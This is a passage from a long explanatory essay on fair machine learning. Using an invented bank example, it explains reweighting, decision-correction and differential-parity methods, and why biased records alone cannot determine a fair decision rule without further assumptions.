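The sign ∝ means that the analyst rescales the two results so that they add up to 1. Each function c expresses one fairness condition, and each λ is a number that depends on how strong the bias was. For demographic parity, c is 0 when the decision is unfavourable. When the decision is favourable, c is 1/p − 1 for members of the protected group, where p is the group's share of the population, and −1 for everyone else. If the protected group is the disadvantaged one and makes up half of the applicants, these values are +1 and −1. The formula multiplies the odds of approval by e^λ for every disadvantaged applicant and divides them by e^λ for every advantaged applicant.

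The method therefore keeps much of the baseline. Within each group, applicants stay in the order the observed rule gave them, and only the overall leniency towards the group changes.

The analyst does not know λ, so the algorithm finds it by trial and correction:

1. Give every record the same weight, set λ to 0 for each listed group, and train a classifier to predict D.
2. Compare the classifier's approval rate in each listed group with its overall approval rate.
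3. Raise λ for a group whose rate is too low and lower it for a group whose rate is too high, in proportion to the difference.
4. Give each approved applicant the weight e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and each refused applicant the weight 1/(1 + e^λ), using the λ for their group.
5. Retrain the classifier with these weights and return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

At the bank, λ would settle at about 0.54 for the disadvantaged group and −0.54 for the advantaged group. Approved applicants in the disadvantaged group would then have a weight of 0.63 and refused ones 0.37, with the weights reversed in the advantaged group. The labels never change, which Jiang and Nachum consider a legal advantage because a court might regard altered labels as falsified data.

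Their first theorem shows that multiplying the observed probability of a decision by its weight gives the fair probability of that decision, times a factor that depends only on the person's features. Training on the weighted record is therefore equivalent to training on the fair decisions, except that some kinds of applicants count for more than they did in the original data. A second theorem shows that a sufficiently flexible classifier will approach the fair rule as records accumulate, provided that λ is correct and that both rules change smoothly with the features. With k features and n records, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(4+2k)), so halving it with ten features takes nearly 17 million times as many records. A third theorem gives a faster rate when the features are so closely related that people vary in fewer than k independent ways.

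The bank shows how much depends on details that the fairness condition leaves open. The published algorithm adjusts only the groups that the analyst lists as protected, so listing one group or both makes a difference:

| Approval rates | Disadvantaged, weaker file | Disadvantaged, stronger file | Advantaged, weaker file | Advantaged, stronger file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 18% | 36% | 37% | 64% |
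| Closest rule with equal rates at each file strength | 27.5% | 50% | 27.5% | 50% |
| Reweighting, both groups listed | 27% | 49% | 26% | 51% |
| Reweighting, only the disadvantaged group listed | 39% | 62% | 37% | 64% |

Both versions of reweighting satisfy demographic parity, but one approves 38% of all applicants and the other about 51%, so requiring equal approval rates does not determine how many loans a bank should have made.

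The reweighted rates also differ slightly between groups for applicants with equally strong files. The recorded gap in odds was wider among stronger files than among weaker ones, so a single adjustment for each group can't remove both gaps. An analyst who believes that group should make no difference at either file strength would have to conclude that this bank's bias did not have the form that demographic parity and the closeness assumption imply, or impose the condition separately at each file strength.

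Recorded decisions may not stay as close to fair ones as this assumption requires. Jiang and Nachum defend closeness as a reasonable description of people who try to be accurate but have prejudices, and say they chose this particular measure because it yields a simple formula. An officer who marks down only women who mention children changes the order of applicants within a group, which is the difficulty Favier and Calders raised about separate cut-offs. The adjustment for women as a group would help women this officer never harmed and do too little for the women he marked down. Zhang and colleagues replace the closeness assumption with one about the auxiliary variable.

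The experiments support the method as a way of meeting fairness conditions. Jiang and Nachum tested it on five public datasets with four conditions each, against an unadjusted model and two established methods, one of which could not handle two of the conditions. Their method left the smallest violation in 15 of the 20 comparisons. In the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000, the violation of demographic parity fell from 0.117 to 0.004 and the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. The error rate rose much more in a dataset on crime in American communities, from 11.6% to 30.1%. However, these error rates measure disagreement with the recorded labels, not with fair ones.

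In another experiment, where the true labels were known, Jiang and Nachum took a standard set of handwritten digits and relabelled a random fifth of the training images as "2". A classifier trained on the correct labels recognised 97.9% of new digits, and one trained on the corrupted labels recognised 88.2%. Reweighting raised the second figure to 96.2%, compared with 94.1% for the next best method. However, the researchers gave the method the correct share of 2s, a tenth, whereas a bank doesn't know what share of its applicants deserve a loan.

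The method is also less exact for some fairness conditions. Equal opportunity, for instance, requires equal approval rates among those who deserve approval, so its function c depends on D*, which is not recorded. Jiang and Nachum replace c with an approximation based on group and the recorded decision.

### Adding a small correction to a model of the decision-maker

The two previous constructions produce a new model to replace or advise the officers. Ravishankar, Shah and Neill (2025), in *Learning Representational Disparities*, instead want to show human decision-makers what they should do differently. One of their examples is a housing agency that decides who receives a voucher, which affects who later finds a home. Their small neural network contains an observed decision-maker, which uses some of the internal nodes, and a desired decision-maker, which uses the same nodes plus one or more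 extra ones. The network therefore keeps the whole observed rule, and the extra nodes contain everything that changes.

Training minimises a weighted sum of four quantities. The first is the gap between the groups' average outcomes Y if the desired decision-maker were in charge. The second is the size of the correction, measured as the sum of the absolute values of the weights on the extra nodes. Penalising this sum pushes unnecessary weights to zero and leaves a sparse correction that a person can understand. The third and fourth are the errors in predicting the observed decisions and the outcomes. In the main experiments, Ravishankar and colleagues gave the outcome gap a weight of 0.99, the size of the correction 0.01, and each of the prediction errors 1,000. The large weights on the prediction errors stop the network from closing the gap by mispredicting the officers' decisions or the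 outcomes.

Their first theorem concerns a much simpler case, which six assumptions define:

| Assumption | Content |
|---|---|
| A1 | The models of observed decisions and outcomes come from the training data and then stay fixed |
| A2 | Group is unrelated to the other features |
| A3 | Once the decision is known, the outcome does not depend on group |
| A4 | There are no features other than group |
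| A5 | The correction has only one extra node |
| A6 | Closing the outcome gap matters far more than keeping the correction small |

A3 excludes discrimination after the decision, such as landlords turning away some voucher-holders because of their race. This is a serious restriction because such discrimination is the main reason for looking at outcomes.

Under these assumptions, training from suitable starting weights finds the smallest correction that closes the gap completely. Let g be 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for the advantaged group (the reverse of S). The desired decision-maker's log-odds, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds of a favourable decision, are:

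desired log-odds = observed log-odds + w × max(0, vg + u)

The theorem gives the best values of the three weights. If the groups' observed log-odds differ by δ, then u is 0 and the sizes of w and v are both √|δ|.

Suppose an agency approves 20% of disadvantaged applicants and 50% of advantaged ones. The odds of approval are 0.25 and 1, so the log-odds are −1.386 and 0, a gap of 1.386. To close the gap, w × v must equal 1.386. Of the pairs with this product, the one with the smallest sum is w = v = √1.386 ≈ 1.177. The correction adds 1.386 to the disadvantaged group's log-odds, which raises its approval rate to 50%, and leaves the advantaged group's rate unchanged.

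The correction raises the lower rate because of how the analyst coded the groups, not because of a principled preference for doing so. When u is 0, the correction has no effect on the group coded 0. If the analyst had coded the advantaged group as 1, the smallest correction would have had w = −1.177 and v = 1.177, and it would have lowered that group's approval rate from 50% to 20%. The two corrections are equally small and both close the gap, so an arbitrary label determines whether 30 more in every hundred disadvantaged applicants get a voucher or 30 fewer in every hundred advantaged ones do.

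Two further theorems relax some of the assumptions. With other features and several extra nodes, the best correction still uses only one node. Ravishankar and colleagues do not prove that training will find this correction, but all 100 of their training runs on artificial data found it. If keeping the correction small matters about as much as closing the gap, the best correction may close the gap only partly, or may push both groups' rates towards 0% or 100%.

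In an experiment with artificial data, the results varied widely with the starting weights. The two groups had approval rates of 1% and 60%. From one set of starting weights, training lowered the 60% rate to about 6%. From another, it raised both rates to more than 95%, and from a third it changed almost nothing. Ravishankar and colleagues recommend training several times and keeping the run with the lowest total loss, which in this example was the first one, where nearly everyone who had been approved lost approval.

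### Tests of the correction on public data

Ravishankar and colleagues also tested the method on three public datasets. None of these contained both a human decision and a later outcome, so they used the datasets' class labels in place of human decisions and generated outcomes artificially. In the Adult dataset, the "decision" was whether a person earned at least $50,000. The tests can show how well the method closes a gap in outcomes, but not whether it would improve a real official's work.

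The generated outcomes followed a simple equation:

outcome gap = |effect of the decision × decision gap + later gap|

The later gap is the difference in outcomes between members of the two groups who received the same decision. In Case I, it adds to the disadvantage that the decisions caused. In the Adult data, women received the favourable "decision" about 19 percentage points less often than men. The decision raised the chance of a good outcome by 60 points, so the difference in decisions produced an outcome gap of nearly 12 points. The researchers added a later gap of 10 points.

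Ravishankar and colleagues compared their method with Learning Fair Representations, a 2013 method that tries to make decisions independent of group. In Case I of the Adult data, their method left an outcome disparity of 0.070, and the older one left 0.120. The older method can remove the decision gap but cannot compensate for what happens afterwards. They write that changing the decisions could not have removed all of the remaining disparity, but their own figures suggest that a decision gap of about 17 points in women's favour would have offset the later gap. The limit may instead lie in the form of the correction or in its training.

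Across the three datasets and five cases, the new method left a smaller disparity than the older one in 13 of 15 comparisons. The two exceptions were in Case V, where there was no later gap to compensate for. The new method's decisions also agreed with the recorded ones more often in all 15 comparisons, as expected, since it penalises large corrections.

It was less predictable which people a correction would affect. In Case V of a German credit dataset, Ravishankar and colleagues divided the records into training and test sets in ten different ways, keeping the applicants and the fairness goal the same. Five of the divisions led to fewer favourable decisions for the age group that had been doing better, and the other five mainly led to more for the other age group. In the Adult data, nine of the ten divisions led to fewer favourable decisions for men, by at least 20 points on average. The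 correction relied most heavily on whether a person was recorded as a husband, because 45% of husbands had high incomes, compared with 9% of other men. An official who followed this advice would be stricter with married men, which may be unlawful and is not obviously what fairness to women means.

In Case III, the researchers set the later gap to exactly cancel the effect of unequal decisions. In the Adult data, women still received the favourable decision 19 points less often, but a later advantage brought their average outcome level with men's. The new method left the decisions practically unchanged, as it should, because its goal was equal outcomes. The older method created an outcome disparity of 0.111 by making the decisions more equal. The problem is that the new method would have left the decisions practically unchanged even if they had come from officers who disliked women.

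### Comparing decisions without an absolute standard

All three constructions so far need a statement of what fairness requires. Yu, Xi and Shetty (2026), in *Differential Parity*, do without one and ask how two sets of decisions about the same people differ. The two sets satisfy differential parity if the difference between them is independent of group. Suppose one recruiter always rates women one point higher than a second recruiter does, and men two points lower. Relative to the second recruiter, the first favours women over men by three points. This is true whichever recruiter is fairer, and even if both are unfair.

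The comparison is symmetrical, unlike equalised odds, where the result can depend on which set serves as the reference. Yu and colleagues report a relative bias only if the difference is unlikely to have arisen by chance and is at least 0.2 standard deviations, the conventional threshold for a small effect.

In most organisations, however, two people seldom judge the same case. Yu and colleagues therefore train a model on one person's decisions and compare each person with the model. Suppose the model rates women 0.2 points above recruiter A, on average, in A's cases, and 0.7 points above recruiter B in B's cases. Then A rates women about 0.5 points above B. The same calculation for men completes the comparison. The model can itself be biased, because its bias cancels out in the subtraction if it makes similar errors in both sets of cases.

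They tested this on 5,500 photographs of faces that the same 60 people had rated for beauty. They compared three of the raters and the average of all 60, using the complete ratings to establish which relative biases existed. When the two sets covered different photographs, the bridge missed 7.5% of these biases and raised a false alarm in 9.5% of the comparisons where no bias existed. Comparing average ratings by group raised no false alarms but missed 64% of the biases.

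A second study examined doctoral admissions at the Rochester Institute of Technology in 2022 and 2023. Five committee members rated each applicant separately and then agreed on a joint rating. In both years, one member rated applicants with an American degree lower than the joint ratings did, by about half a standard deviation. Yu and colleagues suggest warning this member. But in 2022 another member rated such applicants more favourably than all four colleagues did, without differing significantly from the joint ratings. The researchers suspect that this member persuaded the others. If so, the joint ratings partly reflected one person's preference, and the member they suggest warning might have been right.

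Yu and colleagues treat the joint ratings as reliable partly because the 2022 and 2023 ratings showed no bias relative to each other, but a committee with the same prejudice in both years would also pass this check. They acknowledge that decisions can agree with a biased reference and still be biased, and that a company could choose a convenient reference to justify itself. A perfect copy of any record satisfies differential parity with respect to that record. Differential parity is therefore a bias-preserving metric by Wachter and colleagues' test whenever the record is the reference.

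Differential parity therefore measures how far the baseline is from a reference set of decisions, without changing the baseline. It defines fair decisions only if people have good reason to trust the reference set. Yu and colleagues think a committee may find it easier to agree on a set of acceptable decisions than to write a rule for making them. This is plausible for admissions, where many considerations matter at once. A college that wants to ignore race and one that wants equal admission rates could each build its own reference set, and their disagreement about what is fair would then be in the choice of set.

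### Equal outcomes or desert

The housing example shows why that choice matters. Suppose an agency has 100 vouchers and two groups of 100 applicants, one advantaged and one disadvantaged. In each group, 50 people merit a voucher, and nobody can find a home without one. Landlords accept 80% of advantaged voucher-holders but only 60% of disadvantaged ones, because some landlords discriminate. If the agency gives vouchers to exactly those who merit them, 40 advantaged applicants and 30 disadvantaged ones find homes.

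An agency that aims at equal outcomes would give about 57 vouchers to the disadvantaged group and 43 to the advantaged group, so that about 34 people in each group would find a home. Ravishankar and colleagues have this kind of correction in mind when they say that minoritised applicants may need vouchers more often than others. Zhang and colleagues use a desert standard, under which D* is 1 for the 50 people in each group who merit a voucher and 0 for everyone else. Under the equal-outcomes policy, seven deserving advantaged applicants would lose their vouchers to seven disadvantaged applicants who do not meet that standard.

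The argument for compensating is that a voucher is worth less to someone whom landlords turn away, and the agency may have no power over the landlords. Some of the legal scholars whom Wachter and colleagues cite would go further and read EU law as requiring institutions to act against such inequality, whether or not they caused it. The argument for desert is that each decision-maker is responsible for their own decisions. The officers in Case III who refused deserving women would be at fault even if some later programme made up for the harm. Judging by desert would also leave the landlords' discrimination visible in the outcomes, where someone might act on it.

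A desert standard still requires a definition of merit. A student at a badly funded school may get lower grades than she would have elsewhere, and a university that defines merit by grades will then count the school's failings against her. If it defines merit by effort or potential, she may deserve a place, but the university has to judge these qualities from records that the same school helped to produce. Two admissions officers who both accept desert as the standard could therefore disagree about her D*.

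## Why the records alone do not determine the fair rule

Even if everyone at the invented bank agrees on what makes an applicant deserve a loan, its records fit very different accounts of who deserved one. Each row of this table reproduces all four recorded approval rates:

| Reading | Fair rate, weaker files | Fair rate, stronger files | Deserving disadvantaged applicants refused | Undeserving advantaged applicants approved |
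|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit differs by group | 18% disadvantaged, 37% advantaged | 36% disadvantaged, 64% advantaged | none | none |
| Discrimination only | 37% | 64% | 51% of weaker files, 44% of stronger | none |
| Favouritism only | 18% | 36% | none | 23% of weaker files, 44% of stronger |
| Discrimination and favouritism | 30% | 60% | 40% | 10% |

In the last row, 30% of applicants with weaker files deserve a loan. In the disadvantaged group, officers approve 60% of these deserving applicants and nobody else, which gives 18%. In the advantaged group, they approve all the deserving applicants and a tenth of the other 70%, which gives 37%. The stronger files work the same way:

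disadvantaged group: 0.6 × 60% = 36%

advantaged group: 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 64%

The bank's fair approval rate depends on which reading is correct. If half of each group has a stronger file, a fair bank would approve 50.5% of all applicants on the discrimination reading, 27% on the favouritism reading, and 45% if its officers did both. On the discrimination reading, the officers wrongly refused almost a quarter of all disadvantaged applicants. On the favouritism reading, they wrongly refused nobody but lent too freely to the advantaged group. If merit differs by group, the bank has nothing to correct.

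The three readings that involve bias all give the same number of mistakes. Among 200 applicants with weaker files, 100 from each group, the officers decided 19 cases wrongly. These mistakes are 19 refusals under one reading, 19 approvals under another, and 12 refusals and 7 approvals under the third. Among 200 applicants with stronger files, again 100 from each group, the officers made 28 mistakes. So if equally strong files are equally deserving, and bias can only harm the disadvantaged group and help the advantaged one, the records determine the number of mistakes but not who suffered from them.

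Without those assumptions, the records are consistent with almost any share of applicants deserving a loan. If officers ignored merit and approved 18% of the weaker files from disadvantaged applicants by lottery, the records would look the same whether 5% or 95% of those applicants deserved a loan.

### Twelve unknowns and four equations

Zhang and colleagues show how far the records fall short by counting unknowns. For applicants who share the same features X, the analyst wants four fair rates, one for each combination of group and file strength. She also needs eight error rates, because in each combination the officers may refuse some of the deserving applicants and approve some of the undeserving ones. The records supply one equation per combination:

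approval rate = fair rate × (1 − share of deserving refused) + (1 − fair rate) × share of undeserving approved

That makes twelve unknowns and four equations for each value of X. Collecting more files would not add an equation. Recording another feature would not help either, because each new value of X adds twelve unknowns along with its four equations.

Each reading in the table leaves four unknowns by fixing the others in advance. The reading in which merit differs by group sets all eight error rates to zero. The other three give both groups the same fair rates and then restrict the errors. Every reading has four parameters to fit four rates, so they all fit perfectly and none has fewer parameters than the others. Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, including that bias works the same way on weaker and stronger files, lead to the reading in the last row.

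Assuming that people with equally strong files deserve the same decision regardless of group removes only two of the twelve unknowns. Zhang and colleagues point out that a coin toss also ignores group, but it can't represent what people deserve.

Favier and Calders prove more generally that, for any fair probabilities and any observed ones, some biasing process turns the fair ones into the observed ones. In their proof, which they call "almost tautological," the process assigns each person their observed probability regardless of their fair one. Calling a record biased therefore doesn't rule out any fair probabilities unless we also restrict the form the bias can take.

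Favier and Calders argue that much research on fair machine learning makes such restrictions without stating them. They list five common assumptions. One is that a decision that is more accurate for a single group, judged by the record, is also better by the fair standard. Another is that a fair decision needs only a separate cut-off for each group. They prove that each assumption implies that bias preserves the order of people within a group. At the bank, this would rule out weaker files deserving loans more often than stronger ones, but all four readings in the table would remain possible.

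### Whose pay is free of discrimination

Labour economists have faced the same difficulty since 1973, when Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder popularised a way of dividing the pay gap between two groups, such as men and women, into two parts. One part reflects differences in qualifications, and economists often interpret the rest as discrimination. To separate them, the analyst has to know how much a firm that did not discriminate would pay for each qualification, but the pay records show only what people actually earned.

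Suppose a firm employs 100 men and 100 women at these hourly rates:

| | Unskilled work | Skilled work | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | £12 (25 men) | £24 (75 men) | £21 |
| Women | £8 (75 women) | £16 (25 women) | £10 |

The gap in average pay is £11. If the men's rates are the fair ones, the women should have averaged £15, so £5 of the gap is discrimination and £6 reflects skill. If the women's rates are fair, the men should have averaged £14, so £7 is discrimination and £4 reflects skill. The first choice corresponds to the discrimination-only reading at the bank, and the second to the favouritism-only reading.

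Neumark (1988), in *Employers' Discriminatory Behavior and the Estimation of Wage Discrimination*, showed that Oaxaca's estimates follow from different assumptions about employers' discriminatory tastes. An analyst who picks a set of reference wages is therefore making an assumption about the employer's motives. Neumark derived another estimate by assuming that, within each type of work, an employer's prejudice concerns only the proportions of men and women. Such an employer would be equally content if the numbers of both doubled.

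On that assumption, the fair wage for each type of work is the average over everyone who does it, here £9 for unskilled work and £22 for skilled work. The men are then overpaid by £2.25 on average and the women underpaid by £2.25, so discrimination accounts for £4.50 of the gap. This is less than either of the other estimates. Most skilled workers are men and most unskilled workers are women, so averaging puts the two reference wages further apart and attributes more of the gap to skill.

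Choosing among the three estimates requires evidence from outside the pay records. *A test of the measures of non-discriminatory wages* (1992) compared such measures using estimates of how wage discrimination affects employment. Measures that took account of the numbers of majority and minority workers, as Neumark's does, appeared to do better than Oaxaca's. But all these methods control for the type of work, so they are open to included-variable bias if the firm kept women out of skilled jobs.

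### Accurate measurements or equal groups

File strength is itself a measurement, and it may be more accurate for one group than for the other. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities on which people would like to base a decision (the construct space) from the measurements they have (the observed space). For instance, a college may want to admit students with perseverance but have only their answers to a questionnaire. Since nobody can see the construct space, anyone who wants to guarantee a fair decision has to assume something about it.

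One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that differences between people's measurements match the real differences between them, apart from a small error. The opposing assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same distribution of the relevant qualities, so any large gap in their measurements must come from how they were measured. A college can adopt the second assumption as a belief or as a policy, and the mathematics is the same either way. As a policy, it might accept that two groups differ in academic preparation, but attribute this to their schools and decide not to hold it against them.

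Each assumption supports a different method. If the measurements are accurate, a college treats individuals fairly by giving similar decisions to people with similar measurements. A yes-or-no decision can only approximate this, since any cut-off separates some people who are nearly identical. If the groups are equal, the college avoids discrimination by giving them similar decisions overall. Each method fails if the other assumption is true, because equalising decisions when the measurements are accurate treats equally able people differently, and trusting biased measurements passes the bias on.

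No analysis of the measurements can show which assumption is right. Suppose two groups average 60 and 50 on an entrance test. The groups may really differ by 10 points, or they may be equally able and the test may take 10 points off the second group. They may also differ by 4 points, with the test adding another 6 to the gap. The scores would be identical in all three cases. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge the third case, in which a biased measurement exaggerates a real difference. The college would need other evidence, such as the research they cite, which found that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, functioned differently for African-American students.

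*Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) shows how the choice of fairness metric depends on these assumptions. It defines a model as amplifying disparity if the gap between its favourable rates for two groups is larger than the real difference between the groups. A developer who wants to avoid this has reason to require demographic parity if the groups are equal, and equalised odds if the recorded labels are accurate, so developers with the same aim but different assumptions can require different metrics. A model that copies the bank's record perfectly has a gap of 23.5 percentage points. None of that gap is amplification if merit differs by group as the record suggests. On the other three readings all of it is, because each group has the same share of stronger files and the fair gap is therefore zero.

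Yeom and Tschantz consider both extremes unlikely in practice. Arrest records, for example, are probably a biased measure of reoffending, because there is evidence that the police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime, but this doesn't make the records worthless. They therefore propose a range of intermediate assumptions, with a parameter for how biased the data are. An analyst who attributed half of the bank's gap to bias might accept a model with a gap of about 12 points, but would still have to get the parameter from outside the bank's files.

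Three of the bank's four readings assume only that equally strong files are equally deserving, so one group could still have more of the strong files. This assumption is easier to defend than "we're all equal", provided that file strength measures the same thing in both groups.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine whether this would work for a related problem. They consider a computer system that observes a person's behaviour and tries to infer what the person wants. People make systematic mistakes, so the system has to infer two things. One is the person's goal, R, which gives a score to every action in every situation. The other is a planner, p, which turns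 the goal into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. A pair explains the behaviour π if

p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner produces that behaviour from that goal. The proof uses the same device as Favier and Calders's: choose a planner that produces the person's behaviour π whatever the goal is. Watching the person for longer would not help, because the theorem holds even if the system knows what the person would do in every situation. A system that guesses the goal wrong can do badly. Whatever it does on the person's behalf, its shortfall under some goal is at least half of the largest shortfall possible.

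Armstrong and Mindermann then look for the simplest explanation, where simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that generates the goal and the planner. Three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person has no goals and simply behaves this way.
- The person's goal is to do exactly what they do, and they always succeed.
- The person's goal is to avoid doing exactly what they do, and they always fail.

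Any explanation of a person's behaviour has to generate that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour, though it can add as little as a few lines. Reversing both the goal and the planner, the process that turns the goal into actions, gives the same behaviour in a program of about the same length. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore can't show whether a person wants something or its opposite.

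These explanations also apply to the bank if the observed rule is treated as the behaviour, the fair rule as the goal, and the bias mechanism as the planner. Officers with no goal would be deciding at random. If the officers always achieved their goal, every decision they made was right by definition, which matches the reading in which merit differs by group.

The last row of the table can also be reversed. Suppose 70% of applicants with weaker files deserve loans, but only 40% of those with stronger files do. In the disadvantaged group, the officers refuse every deserving applicant and approve 60% of the undeserving ones. In the advantaged group, they approve 10% of the deserving applicants and all of the undeserving ones. This perverse account also yields approval rates of 18%, 36%, 37% and 64%.

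A richer record would not make simplicity more useful, because any regularity that shortens the account with bias also shortens the account without it. Suppose the bank graded files on ten levels, and at every level the advantaged group's approval rate was 10 points plus 1.5 times the disadvantaged group's, as it is at the two existing levels. Ten fair rates and the two error rates from the last row of the table would explain all twenty approval rates. Someone who thinks that merit differs by group could describe the record just as briefly, with the ten rates for the disadvantaged group and the formula that gives the others.

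Armstrong and Mindermann's results hold only for programming languages that are reasonable in a sense they define, because the length of a program depends on the language. They prove that the absurd explanations are short, but only conjecture that a sensible one is longer. They base this conjecture on the amount of detail needed to specify human biases, and on the fact that people disagree about which choices are irrational and sometimes change their minds. They conclude that the system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree in their judgements of one another.

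The parallel is incomplete because a fair rule is not the decision-maker's goal. An officer who wants to keep women from getting loans, and does so without error, is perfectly rational given his goal, but his decisions are still unfair by the bank's standard. The bank chose that standard and can write it down, so it starts with a normative assumption that an observer of human behaviour would have to supply. Its problem is also much smaller. Twelve probabilities describe each kind of applicant, and a few restrictions on them can leave a single answer, whereas nobody has found a short list of assumptions that would single out a person's goals. The bank could also ask a second panel to reread some of the files. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns what can be inferred from observed behaviour alone, and does not imply that the second panel's readings would be useless.

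### Prejudice or mistaken belief

Even an analyst who knew how often the officers had refused deserving applicants would not know why. Some officers may dislike the disadvantaged group, which economists call taste-based discrimination. Others may believe, without disliking the group, that its members are less likely to repay, which economists call statistical discrimination. Economists have usually assumed that such beliefs are accurate. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) shows that dropping this assumption makes it much harder to tell the two kinds of discrimination apart.

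In their model, an employer sees each applicant's score on an imperfect test and combines it with what she believes about the average productivity of the applicant's group. In one of their numerical examples, her estimate of an applicant's productivity gives a weight of 80% to the score and 20% to the group average. She hires anyone whose estimate reaches a threshold, and if she is prejudiced, she sets a higher threshold for women. The score she requires is therefore:

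required score = 1.25 × threshold − 0.25 × believed group average

For men, her threshold is 6 and she believes the average is 5, so she requires a score of 6.25. She requires 6.75 from women. At least three kinds of employer would do this:

| Employer | Believed average for women | Threshold for women | Required score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced, and believes the groups are equal | 5 | 6.4 | 6.75 |
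| Unprejudiced, but has a very low opinion of women's productivity | 3 | 6 | 6.75 |
| Somewhat prejudiced, and believes women are slightly less productive | 4.5 | 6.3 | 6.75 |

Bohren and colleagues call the full set of such combinations an isodiscrimination curve. Hiring records can show which curve an employer is on, but not where on it she is. Learning that women's true average is 4.5 would not reveal her position, because she may not know that average herself. It would, however, rule out the explanation that she is unprejudiced and has accurate beliefs, because such an employer would require a score of only about 6.4 from women.

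Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Nearly half tested whether the discrimination came from prejudice or from the decision-makers' beliefs, but only seven tested whether those beliefs were accurate.

They also ran an experiment to show how an analyst could go wrong. They recruited 589 people online, some in the United States and some in India, to answer 50 mathematics questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw 20 profiles, which gave the worker's country, sex and age along with details such as favourite film, and stated the most they would pay to hire each worker. An employer who hired someone received a cent for each of that worker's correct answers, minus the wage. A cent of pay is therefore directly comparable to one correct answer:

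| | Gap in wage offers | Gap in correct answers | Gap that employers believed existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indians over Americans | 2.14 | −0.65 | 2.72 |
| Men over women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 |

Employers offered Indians more pay than Americans, although the Americans had done slightly better, by a margin that could be due to chance. An analyst who assumed that employers' beliefs were accurate would infer a prejudice against Americans. But employers thought that Indians had answered 2.72 more questions correctly, which is more than enough to explain the higher offers. The analyst would also infer a prejudice against men worth 2.27 cents, because men's advantage in pay was smaller than their advantage in performance. Accounting for employers' actual beliefs reduces the estimate to 0.84 cents.

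Bohren and colleagues identified these beliefs by asking about them. Another method is to give employers several results from the same kind of test for each applicant. As results accumulate, beliefs about the group matter less, and any remaining difference in treatment reflects prejudice. A third method is to tell employers the truth about the group and see whether they change their behaviour. This assumes that information will correct an honest mistake but have little effect on a belief used to excuse dislike.

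When the researchers told the employers each group's true average and showed them ten more profiles, the extra pay for Indians halved to 1.07 cents. This supports the view that mistaken beliefs caused much of the extra pay, although the researchers did not measure beliefs again, and some employers may have responded to what they thought the experiment was about. The information also seems to have widened the gap between men and women from 1.05 cents to about 1.7, though the evidence for this was weaker. Employers who had underestimated the difference in performance now relied on it more. If fair offers must ignore sex, their offers became less fair as their beliefs became more accurate.

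## Assumptions under which a fair rule can be recovered

For each kind of applicant, the records supply four equations and leave twelve unknowns. An analyst therefore needs eight restrictions from somewhere else to reach a single answer. Zhang and colleagues get them from three assumptions about merit and bias:

| Assumption | In symbols | Unknowns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness: given people's features, group does not affect what they deserve | D* ⊥ S, given X and Z | 2 |
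| One-way bias: officers' errors only harm the disadvantaged group and only help the advantaged one | P(D = 1) = 0, given D* = 0 and S = 0; P(D = 0) = 0, given D* = 1 and S = 1 | 4 |
| Auxiliary variable: Z predicts the fair decision but does not change how bias distorts it | Z ⊥ D, given S, X and D*; but Z and D* are related, given S and X | 2 |

The sign ⊥ means "is independent of". Zhang and colleagues support the fairness assumption by citing a 1996 ruling in which an American appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race, sex or age had been different and everything else the same. The assumption leaves two fair rates to find, τ₀ for weaker files and τ₁ for stronger ones.

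One-way bias means officers never approve an undeserving applicant from the disadvantaged group and never refuse a deserving one from the advantaged group. They may refuse some share α of the deserving disadvantaged applicants and approve some share β of the undeserving advantaged ones, as long as neither share is 100%. The assumption rules out reverse discrimination and also some ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a figure and approving an undeserving disadvantaged applicant.

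Under the auxiliary-variable assumption, neither α nor β depends on how strong a file is. Both shares can still vary with every other feature, so officers could, for example, discriminate more in some occupations than in others.

### Solving for the fair rates

In the disadvantaged group, everyone the officers approved deserved it, and they approved a share 1 − α of the deserving. In the advantaged group it is easier to count refusals. Everyone the officers refused deserved to be refused, and they refused a share 1 − β of the undeserving. The bank's four approval rates then give four equations:

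0.18 = τ₀ × (1 − α)

0.36 = τ₁ × (1 − α)

1 − 0.37 = 0.63 = (1 − τ₀) × (1 − β)

1 − 0.64 = 0.36 = (1 − τ₁) × (1 − β)

Dividing the disadvantaged group's 0.36 by its 0.18 eliminates α and gives τ₁ = 2τ₀. Dividing the advantaged group's 0.36 by its 0.63 eliminates β and gives (1 − τ₁)/(1 − τ₀) = 4/7. Substituting 2τ₀ for τ₁ gives 7(1 − 2τ₀) = 4(1 − τ₀), so τ₀ = 0.3 and τ₁ = 0.6. A fair bank would therefore have approved 30% of weaker files and 60% of stronger ones. With these values, α is 40% and β is 10%.

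The same steps work for any four rates. Write μ with two subscripts for an observed approval rate, the first for group and the second for file strength, so that μ₀₁ is the rate for disadvantaged applicants with stronger files. Let G = μ₁₁ − μ₁₀ and M = μ₀₁(1 − μ₁₀) − μ₀₀(1 − μ₁₁). Then

τ₀ = μ₀₀ × G/M and τ₁ = μ₀₁ × G/M

At the bank, G is 0.27 and M is 0.162, so each fair rate is five thirds of the rate at which officers approved disadvantaged applicants.

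The assumption about file strength is needed to choose between discrimination and favouritism. The discrimination-only and favouritism-only readings both satisfy the fairness and one-way assumptions. They fail only because their bias changes with file strength, from 51% to 44% in the discrimination-only reading and from 23% to 44% in the favouritism-only reading.

### Checking the assumptions against the records

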